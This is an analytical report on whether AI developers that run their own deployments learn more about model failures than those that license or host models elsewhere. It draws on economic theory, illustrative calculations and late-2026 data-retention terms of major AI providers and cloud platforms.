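# Whether AI developers who operate deployments themselves learn more about failures

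## Who runs the model, and what it means to learn about a failure

The developer of an AI model builds it, while the operator runs the system from day to day and controls its servers or vehicles. The two can be the same organisation or different ones. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, an arrangement called first-party operation. Other developers license their models to companies that run them under contract, and some publish a model for anyone to run. It is an open question whether a developer that runs the deployment itself finds more of the model's failures, finds them sooner and corrects them faster. A failure here means any behaviour the developer would want to stop, such as giving dangerous medical advice, leaking private data or, for an automated assistant, deleting the wrong files.

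Developers care about this question because testing before release catches only part of what goes wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings and that a model can respond differently to the same input. Customers care because many would rather keep their documents away from the developer, and want to know whether that privacy makes the system less reliable. Regulators have to decide who must watch a system once it is in use, and a duty to report failures does little good if it falls on a company that cannot see them.

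A developer that operates its own deployment may not learn more about failures than one that licenses its model. The operator can run the service without ever reading its logs, and the licensor can negotiate a contractual right to see them. Operating a system, having the right to see its data and noticing a failure in that data are separate things, and one happens without the others more often than one would expect.

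### From the developer's own application to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranged the ways of releasing a model along a scale from closed to open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar one. Both scales track what outsiders can do with the model. Ordered instead by how much control the developer keeps over the running system, the main arrangements are these:

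- The developer's own application, such as ChatGPT. The developer runs the servers and also supplies the screen the user types into.
- The developer's own application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the developer's servers. The language-learning product Duolingo Max reaches OpenAI's GPT-4 in this way. OpenAI processes the request, but Duolingo deals with the learner.
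- A service that the developer runs and a cloud company sells. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates its Claude models on that service while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handles logins and billing.
- A hosting platform, meaning a cloud service that runs other companies' models for its own customers. AWS operates Claude on its platform Bedrock, and Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model by the French developer Mistral, on Azure.
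- Installation on the customer's own machines or devices, from a bank's data centre to a phone. The developer sees whatever telemetry (data the software sends back automatically) the contract allows, and otherwise depends on what the customer tells it.
- Open weights. The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download and run them.

The largest drop in control comes at the end of the list, where people can download the model. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that it loses each of these powers over any downloaded copy. It keeps them over copies it still runs itself, so a developer of open weights may be able to monitor its own service but not use elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some indirect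 signals that remain, including abuse of comparable closed models and the behaviour of modified versions that people host publicly, but acknowledges that these do not fully make up for the lost monitoring.

Under most of these arrangements, someone other than the developer still has information about how the model is used. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who holds it. The maker of an application receives its users' data. The host that runs the model also receives and processes that data, although users and application makers often expect it not to look at the contents. The same is true of a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model, so a host can know a good deal about how a model is used when its developer knows nothing. The exception is when people run the weights on their own hardware,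 which spreads the information across so many small holders that nobody could easily collect it.

### Discovery, diagnosis and correction

"Learning about failures" includes discovering, diagnosing and correcting them. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot told a patient to double the dose of a medicine. The developer discovers the failure when it reads the story and accepts that the incident happened. To diagnose the failure, the developer finds out why it happened, including what the patient had typed earlier, which version of the model answered, and what instructions the application had added. To correct it, the developer changes the system so that the failure stops recurring and gets the changed system to users.

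Diagnosing a failure usually takes more data than discovering it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, include both in their definition of monitoring, which must show that an incident occurred and preserve enough technical and organisational context to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for the exact model and system version and a log of changes between versions. A newspaper story rarely contains either. The developer in the example might still reproduce the bad answer on its own copy of the model, write a fix and apply it to its own service within a day, while a clinic that had downloaded the weights kept running the old version for a year. Running the deployment could therefore matter a great deal for correcting failures and very little for discovering them, or the reverse.

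This report mainly uses four measures to compare arrangements. The first is the share of failures known, which is the fraction of all failures that the developer found out about. It is the most desirable measure but the hardest to get, because it requires a count of failures that nobody noticed. The second is the total number of failures known. A developer that knows about a small share of the failures in a very widely used product may still know of more cases than one that knows about a large share in a product with few users, and a handful of clear cases may be enough to fix a fault.

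The European Commission's reporting template asks when an incident started, when it was detected and when it ended, which would allow one to compute how long discovery took and how long the incident lasted after that. Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end" could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Public records measure a different delay, the time until an incident is publicly reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on media reports, and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days, although the company whose car was involved may have known about the incident the same day.

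The last measure is total use, the denominator that turns a count of incidents into a rate. Abraham and colleagues explain that without it, a rise in reported incidents could mean that each use has become more dangerous, that people use the system more, or that witnesses and journalists report a larger share of incidents. Driving is a valuable comparison for AI models partly because some authorities record miles driven, whereas few people outside an AI company know how many requests its model answers.

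### The chain every failure must pass

For a developer to know of a failure from the deployment's own records, three things have to happen in sequence, and the share known is the product of their probabilities:

share known = chance the failure is recorded × chance the record reaches the developer × chance someone recognises it as a failure

Each probability applies only to the failures that got through the previous step. Epidemiologists have long used the same arithmetic. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen et al., 2014) illustrates it with a disease in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, and the health system reports 55% of those patients. About 30% of infections are reported, so 1,000 reported cases represent about 3,300 infections.

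Now take a model that its developer both runs as its own service and licenses to another firm. The numbers below are invented.

| | Recorded | Reaches the developer | Recognised | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own service | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21.6% |
| Licensed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 3.6% |

Out of 1,000 failures in each deployment, the developer learns of 216 in its own service and 36 in the licensed one. Both deployments record nine failures in ten. In its own service, the developer can see most of those records, but not all, because some customers are promised zero data retention (the service stores no prompts or outputs after processing a request). The records it can see are mostly raw logs that no person will ever read, so the figure for recognition is low. Under the licence, the developer receives almost nothing. Anything it does receive is typically a complaint that the licensee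 has already investigated, and the developer seldom fails to recognise that it describes a failure.

The two deployments have different bottlenecks, so they need different remedies. If the developer could see every record in its own service, the share of failures it knows about would rise only from 21.6% to 27%, because recognition would still limit it. Under the licence, a contract that raised the middle figure from 0.05 to 0.3 would bring the share known to 21.6%, the same as in the developer's own service, without changing the operator. Even without that change, if the licensed product had ten times the use and therefore ten times as many failures, the developer would know of 360 cases there and 216 in its own service, despite learning of a much smaller share.

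Both contracts and law can change the middle figure. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes such a channel in the EU AI Act, which requires an organisation using a high-risk system to notify the provider of a serious incident before notifying the authorities. The figure for recognition depends on people and tools. Operators screen outputs with automated classifiers and review logs afterwards, but Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Having the data on their own servers did not guarantee that operators' monitors would catch the problem.

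For now, the chain is mainly a way to keep arguments about AI clear. Disease researchers can quantify its steps because they can survey people who never saw a doctor. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* used three existing datasets to estimate the share of cases that made it through each step, with ranges instead of single values where the values were uncertain. The equivalent for an AI service would be to have independent reviewers check a random sample of its interactions for failures, but outside researchers rarely have the access to do that.

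### Three candidate answers

One possible answer is that developers who run a service themselves learn things they couldn't get from a data feed. On this view, they see an odd pattern while it is happening, they can change one setting and watch the effect, and the engineer who gets the alert at night works near the people who trained the model.

A second possibility is that how much a developer learns depends on its data rights, whoever operates the model. A developer that has promised not to look at its customers' records would then learn little from running the servers, and a licensor with full telemetry would learn about as much as if it ran the system itself. The worked example has this result built in, since who operates the model affects it only through the three probabilities.

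The third candidate is that outsiders find most of what matters, whoever runs the model. Users complain, researchers probe, journalists investigate and victims go to the police. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, may be undetectable for both developers and operators, and so come to light only through reports from the people affected. Such reports add to what the developer learns through the chain. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that outsiders bring 60% of failures to the developer's attention in both deployments, independently of what its own monitoring finds. The developer then knows of about 69% of failures in its own service and 61% in the licensed one, a difference that would be hard to measure, whereas without outside reports its own service had a sixfold advantage.

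Each of these answers could be right about a different kind of failure. A server fault that garbles replies leaves clear traces in the operator's logs, but a gradual drift towards bad financial advice may be visible only in what happens to the people who took it.

### The ideal comparison

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning a large group of similar customers to one of two services running the same model, one operated by the developer and the other by another company. Within each group, the experiment would also vary whether the developer may read the records. If operation itself matters, the developer should learn more from its own service even when it has the same access to data in both. If data rights matter, it should learn more wherever it can read the records, regardless of who runs the service. If outsiders find most failures, neither operation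 nor access should make much difference. The experiment would also need a count of failures that doesn't depend on either company's monitoring.

The two ways of buying Claude through AWS come close to this, though no commercial arrangement matches it exactly. The models largely overlap and the customer has an AWS account either way, but Anthropic operates one service and AWS operates the other. Anthropic says customers can run workloads on both and switch if one fails.

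Customers choose between the two services, though, so the two groups may differ. Anthropic and AWS both direct organisations with strict compliance requirements, such as US government security levels or health-privacy rules, towards Bedrock, and a hospital will use a model differently from a start-up and complain about different things. The products also differ, because new features typically reach the Anthropic-run service on the same day as Anthropic's own API, but reach Bedrock on Bedrock's schedule. A more serious problem is that data rights change with the operator. AWS processes the data on Bedrock and says that it does not share it with Anthropic. If Anthropic turned out to learn less from Bedrock, one could not tell whether the cause was the operator or the missing data.

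When Anthropic finds a fault through its own service and corrects it in a later model, Bedrock's customers get the better model too, so equal failure rates on the two services would not show that Anthropic learned equally from both. Other developers' services can be harder to compare because they may run different models. A developer may keep its newest and least predictable model on its own servers and license one it understands well. It would then discover more failures on its own service simply because there were more to discover.

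### Knowing and disclosing

Almost all the public evidence concerns failures that somebody disclosed, but a developer can know of a failure for months without telling anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, so vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies told investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet. That could reflect worse products, heavier use or closer press attention, and it doesn't show how many failures OpenAI knew about before others did.

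Developers also volunteer little about what happens after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 transparency index in which developers scored 15% on average for downstream impact, the lowest average of any area.

Reporting laws push developers to disclose the failures they know about, but the deadlines start only once the developer learns of a failure, so one it never discovers has no deadline. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, after a developer learns that its model was involved. If two developers' models fail equally often, the one that monitors more closely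 will have more failures to report and may look worse as a result.

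## What economic theory predicts about operators and licensors

Economists disagree about whether a firm learns more by taking over another stage of production than by contracting with the company that runs it. Arrow (1975), in *Vertical Integration and Communication*, gave one reason to think it does. Firms that buy a material whose supply is uncertain need information about that supply, so they have a motive to merge with a supplier. An AI developer's position is reversed, since it is the supplier and wants to know what happens to its product after delivery. Arrow's reasoning still applies if information moves more easily within a company than between two companies.

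Suppose a developer writes scheduling software for hospitals and licenses it to another company, which runs it. The software double-books an operating theatre, and that company's staff fix the booking by hand without reporting it. If they worked for the developer, one of them might mention the error to a programmer in a group chat. To report it to a separate company, they have to open a support ticket, remove the patients' names and perhaps ask a lawyer first.

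Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, saw no reason why a merger would make any new method of communication possible. Their model assumes that integration makes nothing newly observable, and that any audit an owner can order of its subsidiary is equally feasible when the subsidiary is a separate company. In the hospital example, the developer could require the operator by contract to report every double booking. Staff who fear blame for a mistake might also keep quiet about it no matter who employs them.

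Grossman and Hart allow one exception, that the right to audit may sometimes be a "residual right", and then what a firm can find out does depend on what it owns. This exception matters a great deal for AI. Residual rights are all the rights over an asset that a contract leaves out, and they belong to the asset's owner. They exist because a contract can list specific rights, but nobody can foresee everything. In the simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of books and then wants another print run. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so whoever owns the printing press decides.

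A bank might install an AI assistant on its own machines and agree to send the developer all crash reports. If the developer later suspects that the assistant mixes up customers who have the same name, the crash reports won't help, because the mix-ups don't cause crashes. The developer needs the conversations, but the contract doesn't mention them, so the bank can refuse to share them. If the developer ran the service itself, it could start searching the conversations right away, unless it had promised its customers not to. Contracts are least likely to cover the failures that surprise a developer, so this is probably the best argument for first-party operation in this part of economics.

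In Grossman and Hart's model, the two firms also renegotiate at no cost once the need becomes clear. The bank would then sell access to the conversations if that access were worth more to the developer than the bank would lose by sharing them. But the model assumes that both sides have the same information, and a developer that doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to start bargaining.

The developer could instead negotiate control of the logs from the start and leave the bank in control of the servers. Grossman and Hart make a similar point about insurance sales, where they see the important difference between an employed agent and an independent one as who owns the client list. An insurer that owned the list and the agents' other important assets would be just as integrated as one with employees. On this view, control over the records matters more for learning than control over the machines.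 But in their model, taking control away from one firm can weaken its manager's incentive to invest, and a bank that has to hand over everything it records may decide to record less.

### Learning where people use the product

The economist Nathan Rosenberg gave a different reason to stay involved with a product in use, which he called learning by using. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) recounts his best-known example, the jet engine. After a decade in service, an engine cost only 30% as much to maintain as it had at first, because its users had become better at maintaining it. In software, a team that runs an online shop might discover that the nightly backup slows down payments when it overlaps with a sale in another time zone. The team moves the backup by two hours, and the company that wrote the database may never learn about the problem.

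The people who learned in Rosenberg's example were mostly users, so the manufacturer benefited only if somebody told it what they had learned. His argument therefore supports the claim that operators learn, but it supports the same claim about developers only when they are the operators or when the operators pass on what they know.

Von Hippel explained why information can be hard to pass on. He calls it "sticky" when it is expensive to get to the person who needs it in a form they can use. This can happen because some of it is skill that people can't put into words, because there is too much of it, because the recipient lacks the background to understand it, or because the holder charges for access. He cites a study by David Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which moving the know-how made up between 2% and 59% of total project costs, and 19% on average. Those were industrial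 projects in the 1970s. Copying a log file costs almost nothing by comparison, but working out which lines matter is still expensive.

Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected the solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the paste. Users had run into 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and had since been diagnosed. Of these, 22 had surprised both the developers and the users, and factory staff were the first to notice all 22.

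In one case, the camera on the placing machine sometimes failed to find the metal patterns on a board. The developers had tested it on sample boards from the factory, which were all green. The factory also used light yellow boards, and the camera couldn't pick out the metal against them. The factory staff knew that colours varied but didn't know that the developers would care.

Better data sharing would have prevented only some of these surprises. In 15 of the 22 cases, the relevant information existed when the developers were designing the machine, and in ten of those 15 the developers had it but didn't see why it mattered. For example, they knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape because using solder would have subjected the laboratory to hazardous-materials rules. In the factory, components slid off the mounds of paste. The other seven problems came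 from changes made after the machines were installed. In one case, engineers thinned a plastic film on the boards for an unrelated reason, and the inspection machine's laser began to shine through it and measure the wrong layer.

Von Hippel and Tyre's study is good evidence that use reveals failures that testing misses, but much weaker evidence that developers learn more by operating deployments themselves. The developer and the operator were already the same company, and the study had no comparison group of machines sold to outside factories. Von Hippel and Tyre also counted only problems that somebody had noticed and diagnosed. Most of these had obvious symptoms, such as a machine that stopped working, whereas a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose in fluent prose appears to be working.

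The case for operating the system is stronger for diagnosis. Engineers working on the 27 problems went back and forth between the laboratory and the factory about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times, driving two to three hours each way. They couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had investigated on site. No single fact was expensive to send, but sending everything would have meant moving more or less the whole factory to the laboratory. Von Hippel adds that a boundary between two organisations can raise the cost of such transfers further.

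Suppose an AI coding assistant occasionally deletes a customer's test files. The developer asks for the request that led to the deletion, can't reproduce the fault, asks for the list of files, and eventually learns that the customer's backup program renames files while the assistant is working. If a licensee's security department has to approve each answer, this could take a month. On its own service, the developer could look up the request and the file list in minutes. But the backup program runs on the customer's computer under either arrangement, and running the servers often doesn't let a developer see what happens where people use the model's answers.

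Operating a service might also help a developer learn from other companies' deployments. Von Hippel cites Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who argue that a firm's ability to use outside information depends largely on what it already knows, including what it has learned from its own operations. A licensee's vague complaint will make more sense to an engineer who has traced a similar fault on the developer's own service. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a developer with one service of its own and many licensees could learn more than a developer with either alone.

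### Who pays when the product fails

A firm gains little from access to information if it has no reason to look at it. Under a traditional maintenance contract, the customer pays for the supplier's time and materials whenever the product breaks, so the supplier earns money from failures. Under a performance-based contract, the supplier is paid for the time the product works and loses money when it fails. SupplyChainBrain's *Putting Performance-based Contracting to the Test* reports that the US Defense Department has required such contracts since 2004, with fees that depend on how long equipment such as F-22 fighter jets stays in use without repairs.

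Guajardo, Cohen, Kim and Netessine (2012) tested the idea on maintenance contracts for aircraft engines. According to a SupplyChainBrain article on research led by Morris Cohen of the Wharton School, performance-based contracts were better value than paying for time and materials. Most suppliers have still kept the traditional contracts, which earn them more.

Comparisons like this are hard to interpret because firms choose their contracts. Airlines with old engines and demanding routes may be the most eager to have the manufacturer bear the cost of breakdowns, which would make performance contracts look worse than they are. If a manufacturer offered these contracts only on its most reliable engines, they would look better than they are. Even a large improvement in reliability wouldn't show that the manufacturer had learned anything, since it could prevent breakdowns just by servicing the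 engines more often.

Something similar happens in software. Choudhary (2007), in *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, contrasts a perpetual licence, where the customer pays once and may later pay for upgrades, with a subscription to a service. He points out that earlier research had ignored how this choice affects the publisher's incentive to invest in quality. A simple model shows why it could matter. A publisher gains from fixing a fault if

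cost of the fix < customers lost without the fix × revenue still to come from each

Suppose a fix costs $60,000 and the fault would drive away 50 customers. If each one pays a subscription of $2,000 a year, the publisher would lose $100,000 in the first year alone, so it fixes the fault. If they have already bought perpetual licences and would have spent only $800 each on the next upgrade, the publisher would lose $40,000, so it leaves the fault alone. The model assumes that customers notice the fault, blame the right company and can leave. A subscriber with ten years of records in the system may stay despite the fault. A fault that no customer notices drives nobody away, so the publisher has no commercial reason to look for it under either contract.

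The incentive depends on how the customer pays, which can be separate from who operates the product. For example, an engine manufacturer can be paid for each hour its engine works, even though the airline flies the plane. Likewise, an AI developer that receives a share of a licensee's monthly fees has a reason to care about failures on servers it doesn't run, because it has revenue still to come. A developer that runs its own API and charges by the amount of text processed is paid for wrong answers as well as right ones, and a user who has to ask again pays twice. The developer may still worry about losing that user, but its pricing resembles a time-and-materials contract more than a performance-based one.

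### What licensees know, and what operators may not want to know

A licensee often understands its own work far better than the developer does. A hospital pharmacist can see that a dose is dangerous for a particular patient, while an engineer reading the same conversation would see a plausible answer. Von Hippel gives the similar case of hybrid corn, which researchers developed separately in different localities because each had its own soil, rainfall and pests, and it was easier to work there than to send all that knowledge to one laboratory. The licensee's knowledge of its own work is another reason to give the licensed product the higher figure for recognition, as the earlier numerical example did.

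Licensees can also bring uses that the developer's own customers never try. Suppose a model misreads a clause that appears only in Brazilian leases, and nobody has ever uploaded one to the developer's own service. Even perfect monitoring of that service would not reveal this fault. A licensee that makes software for Brazilian landlords might process 10,000 leases, and the model might fail on 1% of them. If the developer learns of 3.6% of those 100 failures, it will hear of three or four, which is probably enough to find the fault. The factory study gives this argument some support. Users found most of the conflicts between the machines and their existing surroundings within a month of installation, so each new kind of customer may lead to new discoveries.

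Licensing doesn't always lead to more varied use, however. Students, lawyers and many others in dozens of countries use a popular chatbot, while a model licensed to a single bank is used mostly for banking. A developer can also get varied use while running the model on its own servers, by selling access through an API.

Licensees' information helps the developer only if they share it, and they have some reasons to be frank. They have no stake in the developer's reputation and may want a refund or a repair. But they also have their own reputations to protect, and a bank whose assistant has misled customers may not want to tell a supplier so in writing. Other licensees will solve the problem themselves. Von Hippel describes how chip manufacturers gave customers design software that let them create and test custom circuits without going back to the manufacturer each time. AI developers similarly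 let customers write standing instructions for a model. A clinic that catches bad advice about doses can tell the model never to discuss doses, which solves the problem for that clinic but not for any other.

A developer with many licensees can justify spending more to make reporting easier. Von Hippel argues that the incentive to invest in making information easier to transfer grows with the number of times people will need it. By the same logic, a tool that packages a failed request with the model version and settings and removes names might be too expensive to build for one licensee but worthwhile for a hundred.

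A developer that runs its own service may prefer not to look closely for failures. Reporting deadlines start when a company discovers a failure, and a written record of the discovery can help someone suing it. Suppose a review of old conversations would cost $20,000 and lead to a fix worth $50,000 in customers kept. The developer should do the review unless it also expects the findings to bring $100,000 in legal claims that would never otherwise arise. This incentive can reduce learning even if nobody lies, though investigators have also documented cases of concealment. The incentive is weaker when users or journalists are likely to find the fault anyway, since the claims would then arise without the review.

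Licensors can also stay ignorant, by never asking for telemetry. Their ignorance may be easier to defend than an operator's, because a company that had the records on its own servers will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

### A smaller share can be a larger number

Variety affects which failures a developer can encounter, and volume affects how many. The licensed product in the earlier example therefore revealed more failures once it had ten times the use. The table applies the same shares to two products that each fail once per 1,000 sessions.

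| | Sessions | Failures | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own service | 1 million | 1,000 | 216 | 784 |
| Licensed product | 10 million | 10,000 | 360 | 9,640 |

The developer's own service is six times as likely as the licensed product to reveal any given failure, so the licensed product needs six times as many sessions to reveal as many failures.

The total matters most when many failures have the same cause and the developer needs only a few examples to find it. A fault that affects one session in 100,000 would occur about ten times on the developer's own service and 100 times in the licensed product. If each occurrence within each setting has the same independent chance of becoming known, the developer has a 91% chance of hearing about the fault at least once through its own service and a 97% chance through the licensed product. Once it fixes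 the fault, it can offer the correction to everyone.

That calculation holds only for faults that the developer sometimes catches. A monitor that searches only for offensive language will miss wrong doses in ten million sessions just as it does in one million.

The share of failures the developer learns about matters more when each failure needs its own response. If an assistant has revealed private medical records, the developer can fix the cause after seeing a few cases, but someone still has to tell the other patients. Under the licence, the developer would not know about 9,640 failures, and nobody would know whom to warn unless the licensee had found those cases itself. The share also matters for judging whether a system is safe enough to keep running. If the developer took its 360 known cases for the full count, it would estimate the licensed product's failure rate at one in about 28,000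 sessions, when the true rate is one in 1,000. The same mistake with its own service would give an estimate of one in about 4,600, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the licensed product was six times as safe.

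## What each way of distributing a model lets its developer see

Contracts and product documentation largely determine whether anyone keeps a deployment's records and whether the developer may read them. The terms differ a lot between services that look alike to the customer, and companies rewrote many of the terms during 2026.

### The developer's own services

Under its terms of 23 November 2026, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of most API use for up to 30 days. The logs may contain customers' prompts, the model's responses and the results of automated classifiers. Some features have to store more to work. For instance, conversations saved with OpenAI's conversation storage stay on its servers until the customer deletes them.

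In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* said that the company deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days by default. On 10 November 2026, its *API and data retention* said that the company keeps none by default, except for its most capable models, where it keeps them for 30 days. Either the policy became stricter in between or Anthropic describes one practice in two ways.

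The autonomous vehicle incidents mentioned earlier took an average of 170 days to become public, much longer than thirty days. If a developer took that long to hear about a chatbot's bad advice, the conversation would usually be gone from its logs. But when a business user clicks the thumbs-down button or sends a bug report, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. It also keeps conversations for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as breaking its usage policy, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

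Consumer services can give a developer a longer record of how its models are used than business services do. BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, a third-party summary from May 2026, reports that Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for five years if they allow training, which is the default, and for 30 days if they opt out. If that is right, Anthropic's records of consumers' conversations go back much further than its records of what businesses do with the same models.

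Business customers can also ask for zero data retention, which both companies grant case by case. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also promises these customers that its staff can't review their content. So although OpenAI runs the servers that process these conversations, its engineers can't look up what the model told one of these customers yesterday.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the content they flag. A developer can then count the requests its classifiers flag, but it has no content to read from failures they aren't designed to detect.

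Developers also tend to be allowed to read the data they keep to investigate misuse, but not to look for the model's mistakes. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if a classifier detects suspicious activity, and authorised employees may then assess them. Under the terms of 23 November 2026, Google may do this only to check whether the customer broke Google's rules, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant built on Gemini recommends ten times the correct dose. The pharmacy hasn't misused the model, so the conversation shouldn't trigger the classifier, and Google has no reason under these terms to log it.

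Terms that let a developer see data don't show whether anyone looked at it, how many conversations people or software examined, or how many faults they found. Developers rarely publish this information elsewhere. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that developers who restrict access to their models monitor for policy violations, but found little evidence of any organisation sharing summaries of the results.

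### How Amazon Bedrock keeps developers out

When a developer offers its model on Bedrock, it gives up direct sight of how customers use it there. The design, which AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes in outline, works like this:

1. The developer delivers the model and the software that runs it to AWS.
2. AWS copies them into a "model deployment account", a closed-off part of its cloud. AWS has a separate account for each developer, and the developer can't enter its own.
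3. A customer's application sends a prompt to Bedrock. The prompt travels over AWS's network to the copy of the model in that account, and the answer comes back the same way.
4. Any logs stay with AWS or the customer. The developer sees neither the logs nor the prompts and answers.

In the invented example of a licensed product, the developer received one record in 20. On Bedrock, the developer sees no conversation text unless the customer passes some on.

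Often there is no record to pass on. AWS's *Data retention*, in its version of 23 November 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose prompts and answers AWS does not retain, whatever setting the customer chooses. Customers can log their own prompts and answers in Bedrock, but this logging is off by default. If a bank never turned it on and its assistant misquoted a loan rate, there may be no copy of the conversation in Bedrock's logs for the bank, AWS or Anthropic to read, though the bank's own application might have saved one.

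AWS makes an exception for Anthropic's Fable models. It keeps content for up to 30 days and allows its own staff to review it because Anthropic requires human review. In June 2026, the rule had been to send the data to Anthropic instead. By contrast, Amazon (2026) announced two OpenAI cybersecurity models in August and said they were designed so that nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs. Offering a model through a host therefore doesn't necessarily let the host see its failures in the developer's place, and may leave neither company able to see them.

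The AWS service terms of 11 May 2026 allow AWS to tell a developer how a customer uses the developer's model, as long as AWS doesn't share the customer's content. This could include the number of requests, but the developer would also need the number of failures to calculate a failure rate. The terms don't specify what AWS sends or how often.

AWS's earlier documentation on abuse detection also allowed it to compile anonymised figures from its classifiers and share them with developers. It is unclear whether AWS can still do this. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that on 1 June AWS removed a mention of "information sharing with third parties" from its clause on abuse detection. It recorded no change to the broader permission to share information that excludes content, so AWS may still be sharing summary figures with developers.

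AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* describes how AWS asks customers about suspected abuse. AWS sends the customer a report with a small sample of prompt IDs and expects the customer to acknowledge it within 24 hours, investigate, fix any problem and explain what happened, with example prompts where possible. These explanations can provide useful information about failures because the customer knows context that a log would lack. But they go to AWS's trust and safety team, and a customer that never turned on logging may be unable to match the IDs to any text.

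### Google's and Microsoft's platforms

A platform's name does not reliably indicate who runs the model. Google sells one version of Claude that it runs itself and another that Anthropic runs, and AWS does much the same. Microsoft's platform, Foundry, offers OpenAI and Anthropic models under nearly opposite arrangements.

| Service, late 2026 | Who runs the model | Who handles any stored prompts and answers |
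|---|---|---|
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud | Google | Google |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own or Microsoft's infrastructure |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft |

In terms last revised in October 2025, Microsoft states that prompts sent to the OpenAI models it hosts, and the models' answers, are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft's systems flag possible abuse, and its employees may read the flagged conversations. The terms do not require those employees to tell OpenAI about plainly wrong answers they find.

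Customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry can have the model hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Anthropic still operates it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as of 26 November 2026, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag for its review stays in storage on Azure, while classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic can therefore see some of its model's failures even when the model runs on Azure. A customer with a problem can also quote two request numbers from the response, one for each company, so that both support teams can find the same request. That should make diagnosis easier than on a platform the developer can't access.

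Some customers avoid Foundry because of such terms. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. The objections under discussion included Anthropic's role in processing the data and the lack of a European data zone. If banks and hospitals generally choose the services where developers see least, developers will have the least information about some of the uses where mistakes do the most harm.

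Google's terms give developers a more indirect role. For models it calls "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Google and the models' developers use automated tools to check the logs for abuse. A developer's classifier could therefore analyse conversations that its employees aren't allowed to read, though Google doesn't specify which results the developer receives.

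A developer can also influence whether a record exists. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as of 29 November 2026, a customer that wants no logs of its use of OpenAI's flagship models has to apply through Google, and OpenAI decides whether to approve the request. Google stores the logs, so OpenAI has some control over whether Google records a failure without necessarily having access to the record.

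The documentation isn't always consistent. In late November, Google's page on abuse monitoring still said that customers had to share data from Fable 5 with Anthropic, but Anthropic's documentation of 10 November says the retained data stays in Google's environment. Anthropic's account is probably the current one, because it covers the successors to the first Fable and Mythos models, while Google's passage mentions only the first models. A customer who read only Google's page would expect Anthropic to see failures in data that it may never receive.

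### Little or no way back

A customer can also run the model on machines it controls. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini for customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection. A disconnected site can't send telemetry to Google automatically. If the model drops allergies from patient summaries at a hospital with such a site, someone there has to notice, write down what happened, remove the patients' names and send the examples to Google by another route.

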